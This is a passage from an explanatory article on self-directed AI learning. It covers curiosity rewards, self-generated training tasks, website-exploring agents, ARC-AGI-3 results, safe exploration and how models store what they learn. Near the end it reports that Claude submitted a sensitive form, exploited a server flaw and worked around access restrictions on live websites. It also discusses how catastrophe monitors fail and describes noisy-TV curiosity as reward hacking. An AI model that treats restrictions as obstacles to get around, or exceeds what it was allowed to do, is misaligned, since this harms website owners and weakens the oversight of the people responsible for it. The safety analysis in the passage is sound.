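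Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Directed Linear Classification*, studied rules that divide points with a flat boundary. The learner keeps a current guess at the boundary and predicts a point's label from the side it falls on. For n points spread randomly over a sphere in d dimensions, a learner that takes them in random order makes at least on the order of d log n mistakes. A learner that always picks the point farthest from its current boundary makes only about d log log n. For a million points, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3, although the formulas leave out constant factors. For points in any arrangement, they found a learner that labels 99% of them with a number of mistakes that doesn't depend on n.

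These results assume that the learner has a complete list of items and that some rule in the family fits every label. Devulapalli and Hanneke show that if no rule fits, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best rule in the family grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of items, even with the best ordering.

They also assume that the learner always sees the right answer. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, drop this assumption. Their learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it predicts "good" and eats it, much as a company learns more about the applicants it interviews than about those it rejects on paper. They prove that as the number of apples n grows, the number of mistakes must stay constant, grow no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n.

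The √n case shows how missing feedback leads to mistakes. Suppose there are 100 varieties with 100 apples each, and at most one variety is good. A learner that tastes one apple of each variety may eat about 100 bad ones. If it skips a variety to avoid this, it may reject 100 good apples and never find out.

### Asking about the hardest cases

Active learning instead aims to find the rule with as few labels as possible, because a person must label each example the program picks. With the milk, the program would open the middle bottle first. Each bottle it opens halves the range where the cut-off could be, so it needs to open at most 10, while the learner that starts with the freshest may open all 1,000.

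The two approaches therefore make opposite choices. As Diakonikolas and colleagues point out, their self-directed learner picks the example it is most confident about, while an active learner typically picks the one it is least sure of. With a flat boundary, they choose

self-directed: the x with the largest |w·x|
active: the x with the smallest |w·x|

Whether a system should choose easy or hard cases depends on whether its mistakes or its questions are the bigger burden. A robot that could break something has reason to start with easy cases, while a program that needs a doctor to label each scan should ask about the hard ones.

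A learner can be uncertain about an example and still learn little from it. An active learner that keeps choosing photos too blurred for anyone to label will waste its questions. This problem is more serious for agents that explore.

### Four ways to reward curiosity

An agent in an unfamiliar building has no list of items to work through. It may also have no useful feedback, because the only reward from outside might come when it reaches the exit. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. At each step t, the total reward is

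rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

where rₜᵉ is the reward from the environment, rₜⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. The agent learns to repeat whatever raises the total.

The oldest intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent has a model f that predicts its next observation from its current observation o and action a, and it earns more when the prediction is further off:

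rⁱ = ‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ)‖²

Another option is to reward novelty by counting visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, a common formula is

rⁱ = 1/√N(s)

The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so researchers replace the count with an estimate of how familiar an image is. RIDE, a method described in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), rewards actions with a large effect but uses counts to reduce the reward for repeat visits, so that the agent does not just go back and forth between two very different scenes.

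Information gain measures how much new data D changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. If θ stands for the unknown facts, the reward is

rⁱ = KL(p(θ|D) ‖ p(θ))

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, as it did for ensembles. If an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives it a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. Trying the handle again gives it nothing. This is probably the best definition of what a curious agent should want, but it is expensive to compute for a large network. A cheaper substitute is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ.

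Finally, learning progress is the amount by which the agent's error has fallen:

rⁱ = earlier error − current error

### The noisy TV

Prediction error is an unreliable guide to what is worth learning when part of the environment is random. Suppose an agent can watch a television that shows static, explore a maze, or stay in a room it knows well. It can never predict static, so its error there stays at 0.9. In the maze, practice has reduced its error from 0.6 to 0.4. In the known room, the error stays at 0.1.

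| Place | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maze | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Known room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that seeks out prediction error watches static indefinitely. If it seeks progress in reducing its error instead, it explores the maze, and it has a reason to leave once it has learned all it can there and its error stops falling. Simple visit counts don't solve the problem of static, because every frame is a new image with a count of 1. Rewarding information gain solves it in principle, because the agent learns nothing about how the world works from watching static.

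According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the prediction-error reward, described its failure in random environments, and proposed rewarding falling error instead, all in papers published in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this failure by adding a television to a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long enough runs.

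*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the television as a case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The designers wanted the agent to gather useful information and used prediction error as a stand-in, but watching the television produced high prediction error without useful information.

Learning progress is hard to measure because a single comparison of prediction errors can be misleading. If the reward comes from comparing the current network with a saved copy of the old one, it can be negative even when the agent has learned something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses two networks instead. One predicts the next observation. The other learns to estimate how large the first network's errors were, in situations like the current one, before its latest update. The reward is the gap between that estimate and the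 current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

They tested the method on a simulated car that must explore different positions and speeds. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent reached.

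| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error, limited to what the agent can affect | 91% | 13% |

Rewarding learning progress worked best when there was noise, but several other methods explored more when there was none. Hou and colleagues found something similar in a 3D maze, where their method was best in both noisy versions and slightly behind a novelty-based method in the version without noise. The best reward therefore depends on how much of the environment is random, which an agent can't know at the start.

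An agent that uses prediction error to choose what to study may pick things it can't learn. Using learning progress can lead it to study things nobody needs, because even a perfect measure of progress would not show whether a skill is useful. For example, an agent could make steady progress for years by memorising telephone numbers.

### Picking from thousands of goals

Learning progress can also guide the choice of goals. For each goal, it is the change in the agent's chance of success. Ideally, the choice would depend on how much the agent will improve with practice, but that can't be observed in advance, so most methods estimate it from recent improvement.

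This is difficult when there are many goals. If an agent stops to test itself on each of 25,000 goals, it spends most of its time on tests. If it updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, the estimate leaves out any improvement from practising other goals. Experts can group similar goals in advance, but only if they know which goals are similar.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict the agent's chance of success, C(g), from the text of the goal. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, each attempt also updates its predictions for related goals. The system keeps earlier versions of the predictor and calculates

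progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

For example, if the agent's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for one goal and falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for another, their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent practises the first goal three times as often. The formula ignores the sign of the change so that the agent also returns to skills it is losing. A goal whose estimate stays at zero gets no practice under this rule, but the agent also picks some goals at random in case one of them has become learnable.

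The test was a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, and feeds plants or other animals to baby animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants its prey would need. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore, the hardest skill. Over 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach at least 90% success in every category. A method with expert groupings learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could easily avoid.

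The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters (individual weights), and the game was fully predictable. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world. MAGELLAN also chose only from goals the researchers supplied.

### Writing its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, the system writes the tasks too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play two roles, a proposer that writes short programming exercises and a solver that attempts them. Each exercise is built from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver has to work out one of the three:

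- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that would produce a given output
- the program, given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description

The software runs each program in Python to get the answers, so the proposer does not need to know them. The software rejects programs that crash, use banned packages, or give different outputs on two runs. The process started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

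The solver attempts each exercise several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1
r = 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Successes | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer earns nothing for an exercise that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, the formula favours the hardest exercises that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. An exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, the highest possible reward. As the solver improves, old exercises earn less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

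The researchers then tested the model on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives average scores before and after training for three sizes of the same coding model.

| Model size (parameters) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Most of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. The method helped a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, less. That model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on human-selected problems, and it occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying.

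The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no outside exercises. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code. That earlier training probably contributed a lot to the gains, because the version that had specialised in code beforehand improved more than the general version of the same size.

The solve rate also measures learning only indirectly. Suppose a program does a scrambling calculation too long for the solver to follow, then returns 0 or 1. The solver can only guess, so it will be right about half the time, and the proposer will get a reward of about 0.5 for an exercise that teaches nothing. This is the noisy TV problem again, even though the program isn't random. Because equally difficult tasks can differ in how much they teach, *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how each task would change the solver's weights and rewards the proposer if that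 change would also help on a small set of reference tasks. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics.

### Tasks for agents

Good tasks are harder to write for an agent that works through many steps in a changing environment. A proposer that hasn't explored the environment may set an impossible task, such as putting an apple in a fridge when there is no apple. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer has to do each task before setting it for the solver. It explores, announces a task, carries it out, and saves a snapshot of the result. It can also save snapshots of useful intermediate steps. The solver starts from the same place with only the written task, and the software compares the solver's results with the snapshots.

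The saved steps matter because the training method learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same reward, it has nothing to learn from. With G attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of this under a simple pass-or-fail reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a solver has a 5% success rate on a hard task, the chance that it fails all eight attempts is about 66%. Explorer-Zero gives partial credit for each saved step the solver reaches, so a near miss scores higher than an attempt that made no progress.

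The table gives agents' success rates before training, after training on their own tasks, and after training on tasks written by people.

| Test environment | Before | Own tasks | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps, larger model) | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% |

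In AppWorld, the agent came within three percentage points of one trained on human-written tasks, which had taken people five months to prepare. An agent that trained first on its own tasks and then on the human-written ones reached 69.2%. When the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment without exploring it, the success rate was only 29.5%. Exploring first raised the rate to 45.8%, and also saving the intermediate steps raised it to 59.7%.

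This is strong evidence that agents can produce much of their own training material, at least where software can check the outcome. The software checks only whether the agent completed the task, and Liu, Belli and colleagues note that these checks do not measure whether a task is safe or appropriate.

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to open-ended questions about documents, using a frozen copy of the model to grade answers that no program can check. They found that the task-setter has to keep learning too, or its tasks do not stay near the limit of what the solver can do.

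### Who is choosing?

One can object that none of these systems chooses for itself, because people wrote the rules they choose by. In Absolute Zero, the researchers wrote the reward formula, the three types of exercise, the instructions to the model, and the list of banned packages. The proposer learned to produce whatever scored well under those conditions.

The differences between projects support this objection, because researchers chose what to reward in each one. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of them. R-Zero rewards its task-setter for questions that leave the solver uncertain and penalises repetition, while Agent0 also rewards tasks that make the solver use tools. Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solver's success rate, so it is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Under that formula, a task solved in two of eight attempts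 earns the same reward as one solved in six, whereas in Absolute Zero it earns three times as much. Explorer-Zero also adds a bonus for each intermediate step, and the task-setter responded by increasing the average number of steps per task from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training.

The opposite answer is that the system makes the choices, even though people wrote the rule for choosing. In Absolute Zero, nobody picked the exercises or could have listed them in advance. The rule depends on what the solver can currently do, so it leads to different exercises for different models, and for the same model later in training. Similarly, evolution shaped what children find interesting, but we still say that a child who takes apart a radio chose to do it.

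I think both answers are right about different decisions. People set the rule for what counts as worth learning, and the system used it to choose what to learn. Some rules leave the system more choice than others. The milk learner can choose only the order of 1,000 bottles. MAGELLAN can choose among 25,000 goals, and Absolute Zero can choose almost any short program that gives consistent results. The agents on the simulated island had even more freedom, since their starting file only described them as curious and easily bored.

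The more a rule leaves open, the less people can predict from it what a system will learn, so they have to look at the tasks themselves and keep looking as the tasks change. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) says that a generated task should be possible, learnable for the current system, and relevant to the ability that people want. Software can check whether a task is possible before training starts, and repeated attempts show whether the system can learn it. Relevance is harder to establish. The paper finds that when people have a fixed goal, existing checks do not show that tasks which change during training still serve that goal.

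## How does it explore an unfamiliar environment, and at what risk?

An agent usually cannot explore all of a new environment, and what it learns is useful only if it helps with something people later want. A team at Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) has trained agents with a reward that measures this usefulness, which intrinsic rewards such as learning progress do not.

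### Studying a website before the questions arrive

In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to study a website before anyone gave them a task there. The agent has up to 500 steps or twelve hours to explore. At each step it gets a text description of the visible part of a page, then clicks, scrolls, opens an address, goes back or stops. It writes a guide to the site as it explores. One guide, to a 2024 conference website, summarises 31 pages and gives the address of each, and its entry on poster printing includes the price and the deadlines. When someone later asks a question about the site, the software puts the guide in the model's context.

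During training, the reward for a guide K is the success rate with the guide minus the success rate without it:

R(K) = Success(T | K) − Success(T | ∅)

Here T is a set of questions about the site with known answers, and ∅ means no guide. If the agent answers 6 of 30 questions correctly without the guide and 12 with it, the reward is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The reward is zero if the guide is accurate but helps with none of the questions, and negative if the guide is misleading.

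This reward takes a lot of computation, because an agent has to work through all the questions again for every new guide. It also arrives only after hundreds of steps, so it doesn't show which steps were useful. The researchers therefore used it to select examples for the model to imitate. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, wrote three guides to each training site, and the smaller model learned to reproduce the steps that led to the best one. Those explorations took about 375 steps on average. In the second stage, the smaller model explored the sites itself, wrote several guides to each, and trained on its own best attempts. It did this twice, but the second round added little.

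The researchers tested two models on 44 websites from two benchmarks, 40 from WebWalker and four from WebVoyager. They removed questions that the models could answer from memory, which left 1,427. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, depending on who wrote the guide.

| Author of the guide | Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | Seed-OSS-36B, WebWalker | Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | Seed-OSS-36B, WebVoyager |
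|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 22.0 | 16.3 | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| Same model, before training | 19.5 | 16.7 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9 | 31.3 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Same model, after training | 40.9 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |

In the second row, the researchers gave the untrained models detailed instructions for exploring and writing a guide. The models gained almost nothing or got worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' guides were often noisy or contained false information, which later distracted the agent. After training, the same models wrote guides that beat their teacher's on WebWalker and roughly matched them on WebVoyager.

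One question about the conference site shows how a guide helps. The question was how many days separated the deadline for ordering a printed poster from the announcement of a change to the venue page. Without a guide, the agent found the deadline but not the announcement. It reasoned that conferences usually announce venues three to six months ahead, made up a date, and answered 190 days. With a guide, the agent already had the deadline and could see that the announcement date was missing, so it looked for the date, found it on its second step, and correctly answered 96 days.

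Guides also reduced the average number of steps per WebWalker question from 24.3 to 20.1. If an exploration used all 500 steps, the agent would have to answer almost 120 questions before the guide saved that many. Exploration makes most sense for a site the agent will use often, or when accuracy matters much more than speed.

Since a guide is plain text, one model can write it and another can use it. On conference websites, the small model Qwen3-14B got 35.6% of questions right with a guide written by a trained model, compared with 31.3% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash without one. On websites about games, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 30.7% with guides of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 39.7% with guides twice as long, but changed little with even longer ones.

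### The guidance came earlier

Zhang and colleagues call most research on "self-evolving" agents largely an illusion, because the agents improve only while people supply rewards and procedures. They say their own agents need neither. This is mostly true when an agent arrives at a new website, but the training used 600 labelled questions about 20 websites. The researchers also wrote the teacher's instructions, which specified how to divide the pages, how long the guide should be, and what a good summary contains.

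The agent still gets some help after training. When the researchers let agents explore large sites from the homepage, the runs were often long and the results unstable, so the software first maps the site to give the agent a starting point. It groups pages by address and gives each page an importance score, equal to 0.7 times the number of pages that link to it plus 0.3 times the number it links to.

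Human guidance now comes earlier, during training, which still saves a lot of work. Answers for 20 sites were enough to train agents that could study 44 others, and the method doesn't limit them to 44. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, training put a small part of System M's function, deciding where to look next, into the model's weights.

The early guidance also affects what the agent looks for. Its reward came from factual questions, so it learned to record facts that help answer such questions. Booking a hotel room requires knowing what each button does and which ones charge a credit card. The reward did not teach the agent to find this out, and the tests did not check whether it had.

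### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games whose rules they must discover by themselves. Each game is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, the ability to click on any square, and an undo button. The official instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but they do not explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules that the player has discovered. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that knowledge of human culture would help little.

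The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a person takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, the score for that level is

(h/a)²

Ten members of the public try each game, and the human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finish it. If h is 10, an agent that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The testers stop an agent that takes more than about five times as many actions as the baseline. An agent can earn a little extra for beating the baseline on a level, but this cannot make up for levels it fails to finish.

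Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an agent that finishes only the first level at human speed gets 6.7% for the game. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score among models at launch, 0.5%. An agent would score about the same by finishing the first level of one such game in thirteen at human speed and nothing else.

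The score counts only actions that affect the game. The agent can think without limit between moves, so the score measures how much it learns from each action, regardless of how much computation that takes.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows verified scores on games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only its own notes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

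| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on 18 November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the standard scores for November. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% on the adapted one.

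In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these two changes. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

These settings only keep the model from losing what it has worked out, and give it no information about the games. The adapted score is therefore probably the better guide to what an agent can discover in practice, where developers can choose how it stores information. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

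A third kind of result depends on strategies that people designed for these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against every move so far, and plan with it. Two Claude models together scored 99% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and which designers can study in advance. Such strategies can transfer badly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with software other researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

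The best models seem to explore efficiently because they think a lot before they act. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the pieces. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves.

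Smaller systems can explore in a similar way if people tell them how. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Each agent forms a hypothesis about a rule, tests it with a short series of moves, and records in its files whether the hypothesis was right. The best version scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition.

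### Are autonomous learners still decades away?

In 2026, Dupoux and colleagues estimated that fully autonomous, broad learning systems were probably decades away. That same year, agents went from failing almost every level of ARC-AGI-3 to matching people on it. This doesn't contradict the estimate, because the benchmark tests only part of what such a system would need.

It tests central abilities of a self-directed learner: exploring efficiently, working out rules and a goal from what it sees, and planning. But the agent doesn't decide which game to learn or whether it is worth learning. Every game has a solution, the screen shows when a level is complete, and nothing moves until the agent acts. The official score also doesn't depend on whether the agent could use what it learned in one game a month later.

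The early scores may have understated how well models could explore. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. Some of the original gap may have come from models' difficulty with images and space, and some of the later progress may reflect better perception.

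Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive on the day of its release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key question was how robustly the model can build models of new environments. He expected many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where answers can be checked. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, since its answers are easy to check.

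Still, the results are a reason to be less confident in estimates of "decades". One of the hardest-looking parts of the problem took about eight months, which most people in the field did not expect in March. The remaining parts include lasting memory, choosing goals, and learning where mistakes do damage.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can find out what a button does by pressing it, because a mistake wastes only a few moves. Some games have an undo button, and the agent can restart the current level at any time by using one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

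An action is irreversible if nothing the agent does afterwards can restore the earlier situation. Sending an email and deleting the only copy of a file are both irreversible. An agent that learns by trying things may discover that an action is irreversible only after taking it.

Curiosity makes this more likely. A robot that earns a reward for novelty has never seen the bottom of the stairs, so the reward gives it a reason to go there. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that standard exploration methods assume an agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. Most physical machines would break before they had explored very much. The researchers proposed that an agent should explore only where it can probably get back:

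P(return) ≥ δ

If δ is 0.99, for example, the agent may enter a crater only if its chance of getting out again is at least 99%. A version of this rule was tested on a simulated exploration of Martian terrain. Finding the best exploration plan that satisfies the rule is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm looks for a safe plan that may not be the best.

To apply the rule, the agent must estimate its chance of returning from a place before it goes there. A rover can base this estimate on the slope of the ground ahead, but an agent on an unfamiliar website may have only the label on a button.

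The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that efficient exploration is also safer, because an agent that needs fewer actions is less exposed to hazards. This is a good reason to prefer agents that think before they act, but even an efficient agent can delete a database with a single action.

### A limit on expected cost

Another approach gives the agent two scores. One is the ordinary reward r, and the other is a cost c for anything harmful. The agent should find the way of acting, or policy π, that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit d:

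maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Researchers call the problem of maximizing reward under a limit on average cost a constrained Markov decision process. For example, a delivery robot could get a reward for each parcel it delivers and a cost of 1 each time it bumps into a wall. With a limit of 2 per day, it could deliver as quickly as possible while averaging no more than two bumps a day.

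Engineers could instead subtract a penalty for each bump from the reward, but then the robot could make up for any number of bumps by delivering more parcels. A separate limit on bumps prevents this. It also lets engineers decide how many bumps they can accept without having to decide how many parcels a bump is worth.

A limit on expected harm works well for frequent, minor harms but not for rare disasters, because the average can be low even if the worst outcome is terrible. Suppose an agent works on a company's computers, and its limit is an expected harm of 5 points per day. Its small mistakes average 3 points per day. Deleting the customer database counts as 10,000 points, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent will do it. This adds 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 point, for a total of 4, which is within the limit.

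If the company runs 1,000 such agents for 30 days, it should expect three deletions, even though every agent follows the rule. The chance of at least one deletion is about 95%.

The company could assign a higher cost to a deletion. If C is the cost of the disaster and p is its probability, the limit guarantees only that

p ≤ d/C

With a penalty of one million, p, each agent's chance of a deletion, could be at most 5 in a million per day. The same 1,000 agents would then have up to a 14% chance of at least one deletion in the month. A higher penalty makes the disaster rarer, but no finite penalty rules it out. Engineers can also limit the probability of disaster directly, or limit the average penalty in the worst 1% of cases. These rules give more weight to rare events, but they still depend on the agent's estimates of how likely those events are.

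Those estimates are least reliable in an unfamiliar environment. An agent that learns from experience how much harm its actions do can't learn how harmful a disaster is without causing one, unless it has a simulator or someone warns it. Engineers can avoid this by banning certain actions completely, if they know which ones to ban. They can remove the delete command, for example, but they may not realise that another command overwrites the same file.

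### Asking a person first

A person can often recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents that learned to play Atari video games. A person watched the agent play and blocked any action that was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in the table-tennis game *Pong*. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision.

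The person spent about four hours on oversight. In games such as *Pong*, where the catastrophe was easy to recognise, the method prevented every catastrophe without slowing the agent's learning. It did less well in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The network blocked many of these deaths but not all, because the agent found situations where the network failed to recognise the danger.

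Four hours was enough only because the games were simple and the second network could take over. The researchers concluded that their method would need too much human labour to be feasible in more complex environments. If a person takes one second to check each action, checking ten million actions would take almost 2,800 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

Agents built on language models need far fewer actions to learn something. One of Zhang's agents takes at most 500 steps on a website, so a person who spent five seconds on each step could check them all in about 42 minutes. That is reasonable for one important site, but checking 1,000 sites would take almost 700 hours, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless clicks may not look closely at the next one.

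Approving only the risky steps takes less time, but someone or something has to decide which steps are risky. If the agent decides, it will ask for help only with dangers it recognises, so it may miss the ones that make an unfamiliar environment dangerous. A separate program can decide instead, but it can fail in the same way as the network in *Road Runner*.

### Claude on real websites

Agents already act on live websites, where mistakes affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude did things on the internet that it should not have. In different cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions on access to data or on its own tool for fetching web pages.

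Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

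Anthropic collected these examples from evaluations and internal use, not from a study of learning, so they can't show whether agents that explore in order to learn would do such things more often. They do show that a capable agent may treat a restriction as another obstacle to its goal. This matters for self-directed learning because an exploring agent meets many restrictions whose purpose it does not know. Finding a way around a barrier is often the solution in a puzzle game, but a barrier on a website may be there to protect someone.

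Zhang's agents were safer partly because they had few actions. The actions listed in the paper do not include typing, so an agent could read a form but not fill in its text fields. Such limits work only if the agent cannot get around them, and they also restrict what it can learn. The same is true of keeping agents off the live web. An agent that practises on copies of websites can't damage the originals, but a copy contains only what its makers thought to include, so the agent may meet things on the live site that it hasn't practised on.

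## Where does it keep what it learns, and what does it forget?

An agent that has explored a website or worked out the rules of a game must keep what it learned, or it will have to start again next time. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by where the learning is kept: in the current context, in an external store such as a file, or in the model's weights.

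In their notation, a system's answer to an input x is a random draw from p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state. The state includes the conversation so far, any saved notes, and the weights. If z never changes, the system is frozen, and the same question always gets the same range of answers. Each level of learning changes a different part of z.

### One correction in three places

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to take $5 off every order in an online shop. The agent subtracts 5 from each total, but the shop stores prices in cents, so customers save five cents. The programmer points out the mistake.

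The correction is now in the context. The agent fixes the code and handles prices correctly for the rest of the session. When the session ends, the correction is gone, and the agent may make the same mistake in the next session.

The agent could also write "Prices in this shop are in cents" to a file that its software loads at the start of every session. The note lasts until someone changes or deletes it. One short note adds very little text to each session, but 1,000 notes of 20 tokens each would add 20,000 tokens. Large collections of notes therefore need a search function, which may fail to find the right note.

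Finally, the system could turn the correction into training examples and adjust the model's weights. The model would then expect cents without needing a note. But nobody could find the correction by reading the weights, because training spreads the change over many numbers that also affect other answers. The model might also start to assume cents in shops that use dollars.

| | Context | Outside store | Weights |
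|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends, or the software shortens the text | Until someone changes or deletes it | Until later training overwrites it |
| Main cost | Room in the context | Storage, search, and room in the context at each use | Training, but nothing extra per answer |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Yes, if it is plain text | Usually not |
| Can a person delete it? | Yes, by starting a new session | Yes, one note at a time | Usually only by restoring an older copy, which also removes everything learned since |

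A system can use all three levels at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it can also keep separate notes or weights for each user, or update one version that everyone shares. With shared weights, one programmer's correction would affect every customer, including those whose shops use dollars.

### A lost instruction

Text is easy to read and delete, but it isn't always reliable as memory. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". These instructions had worked well on a small test inbox.

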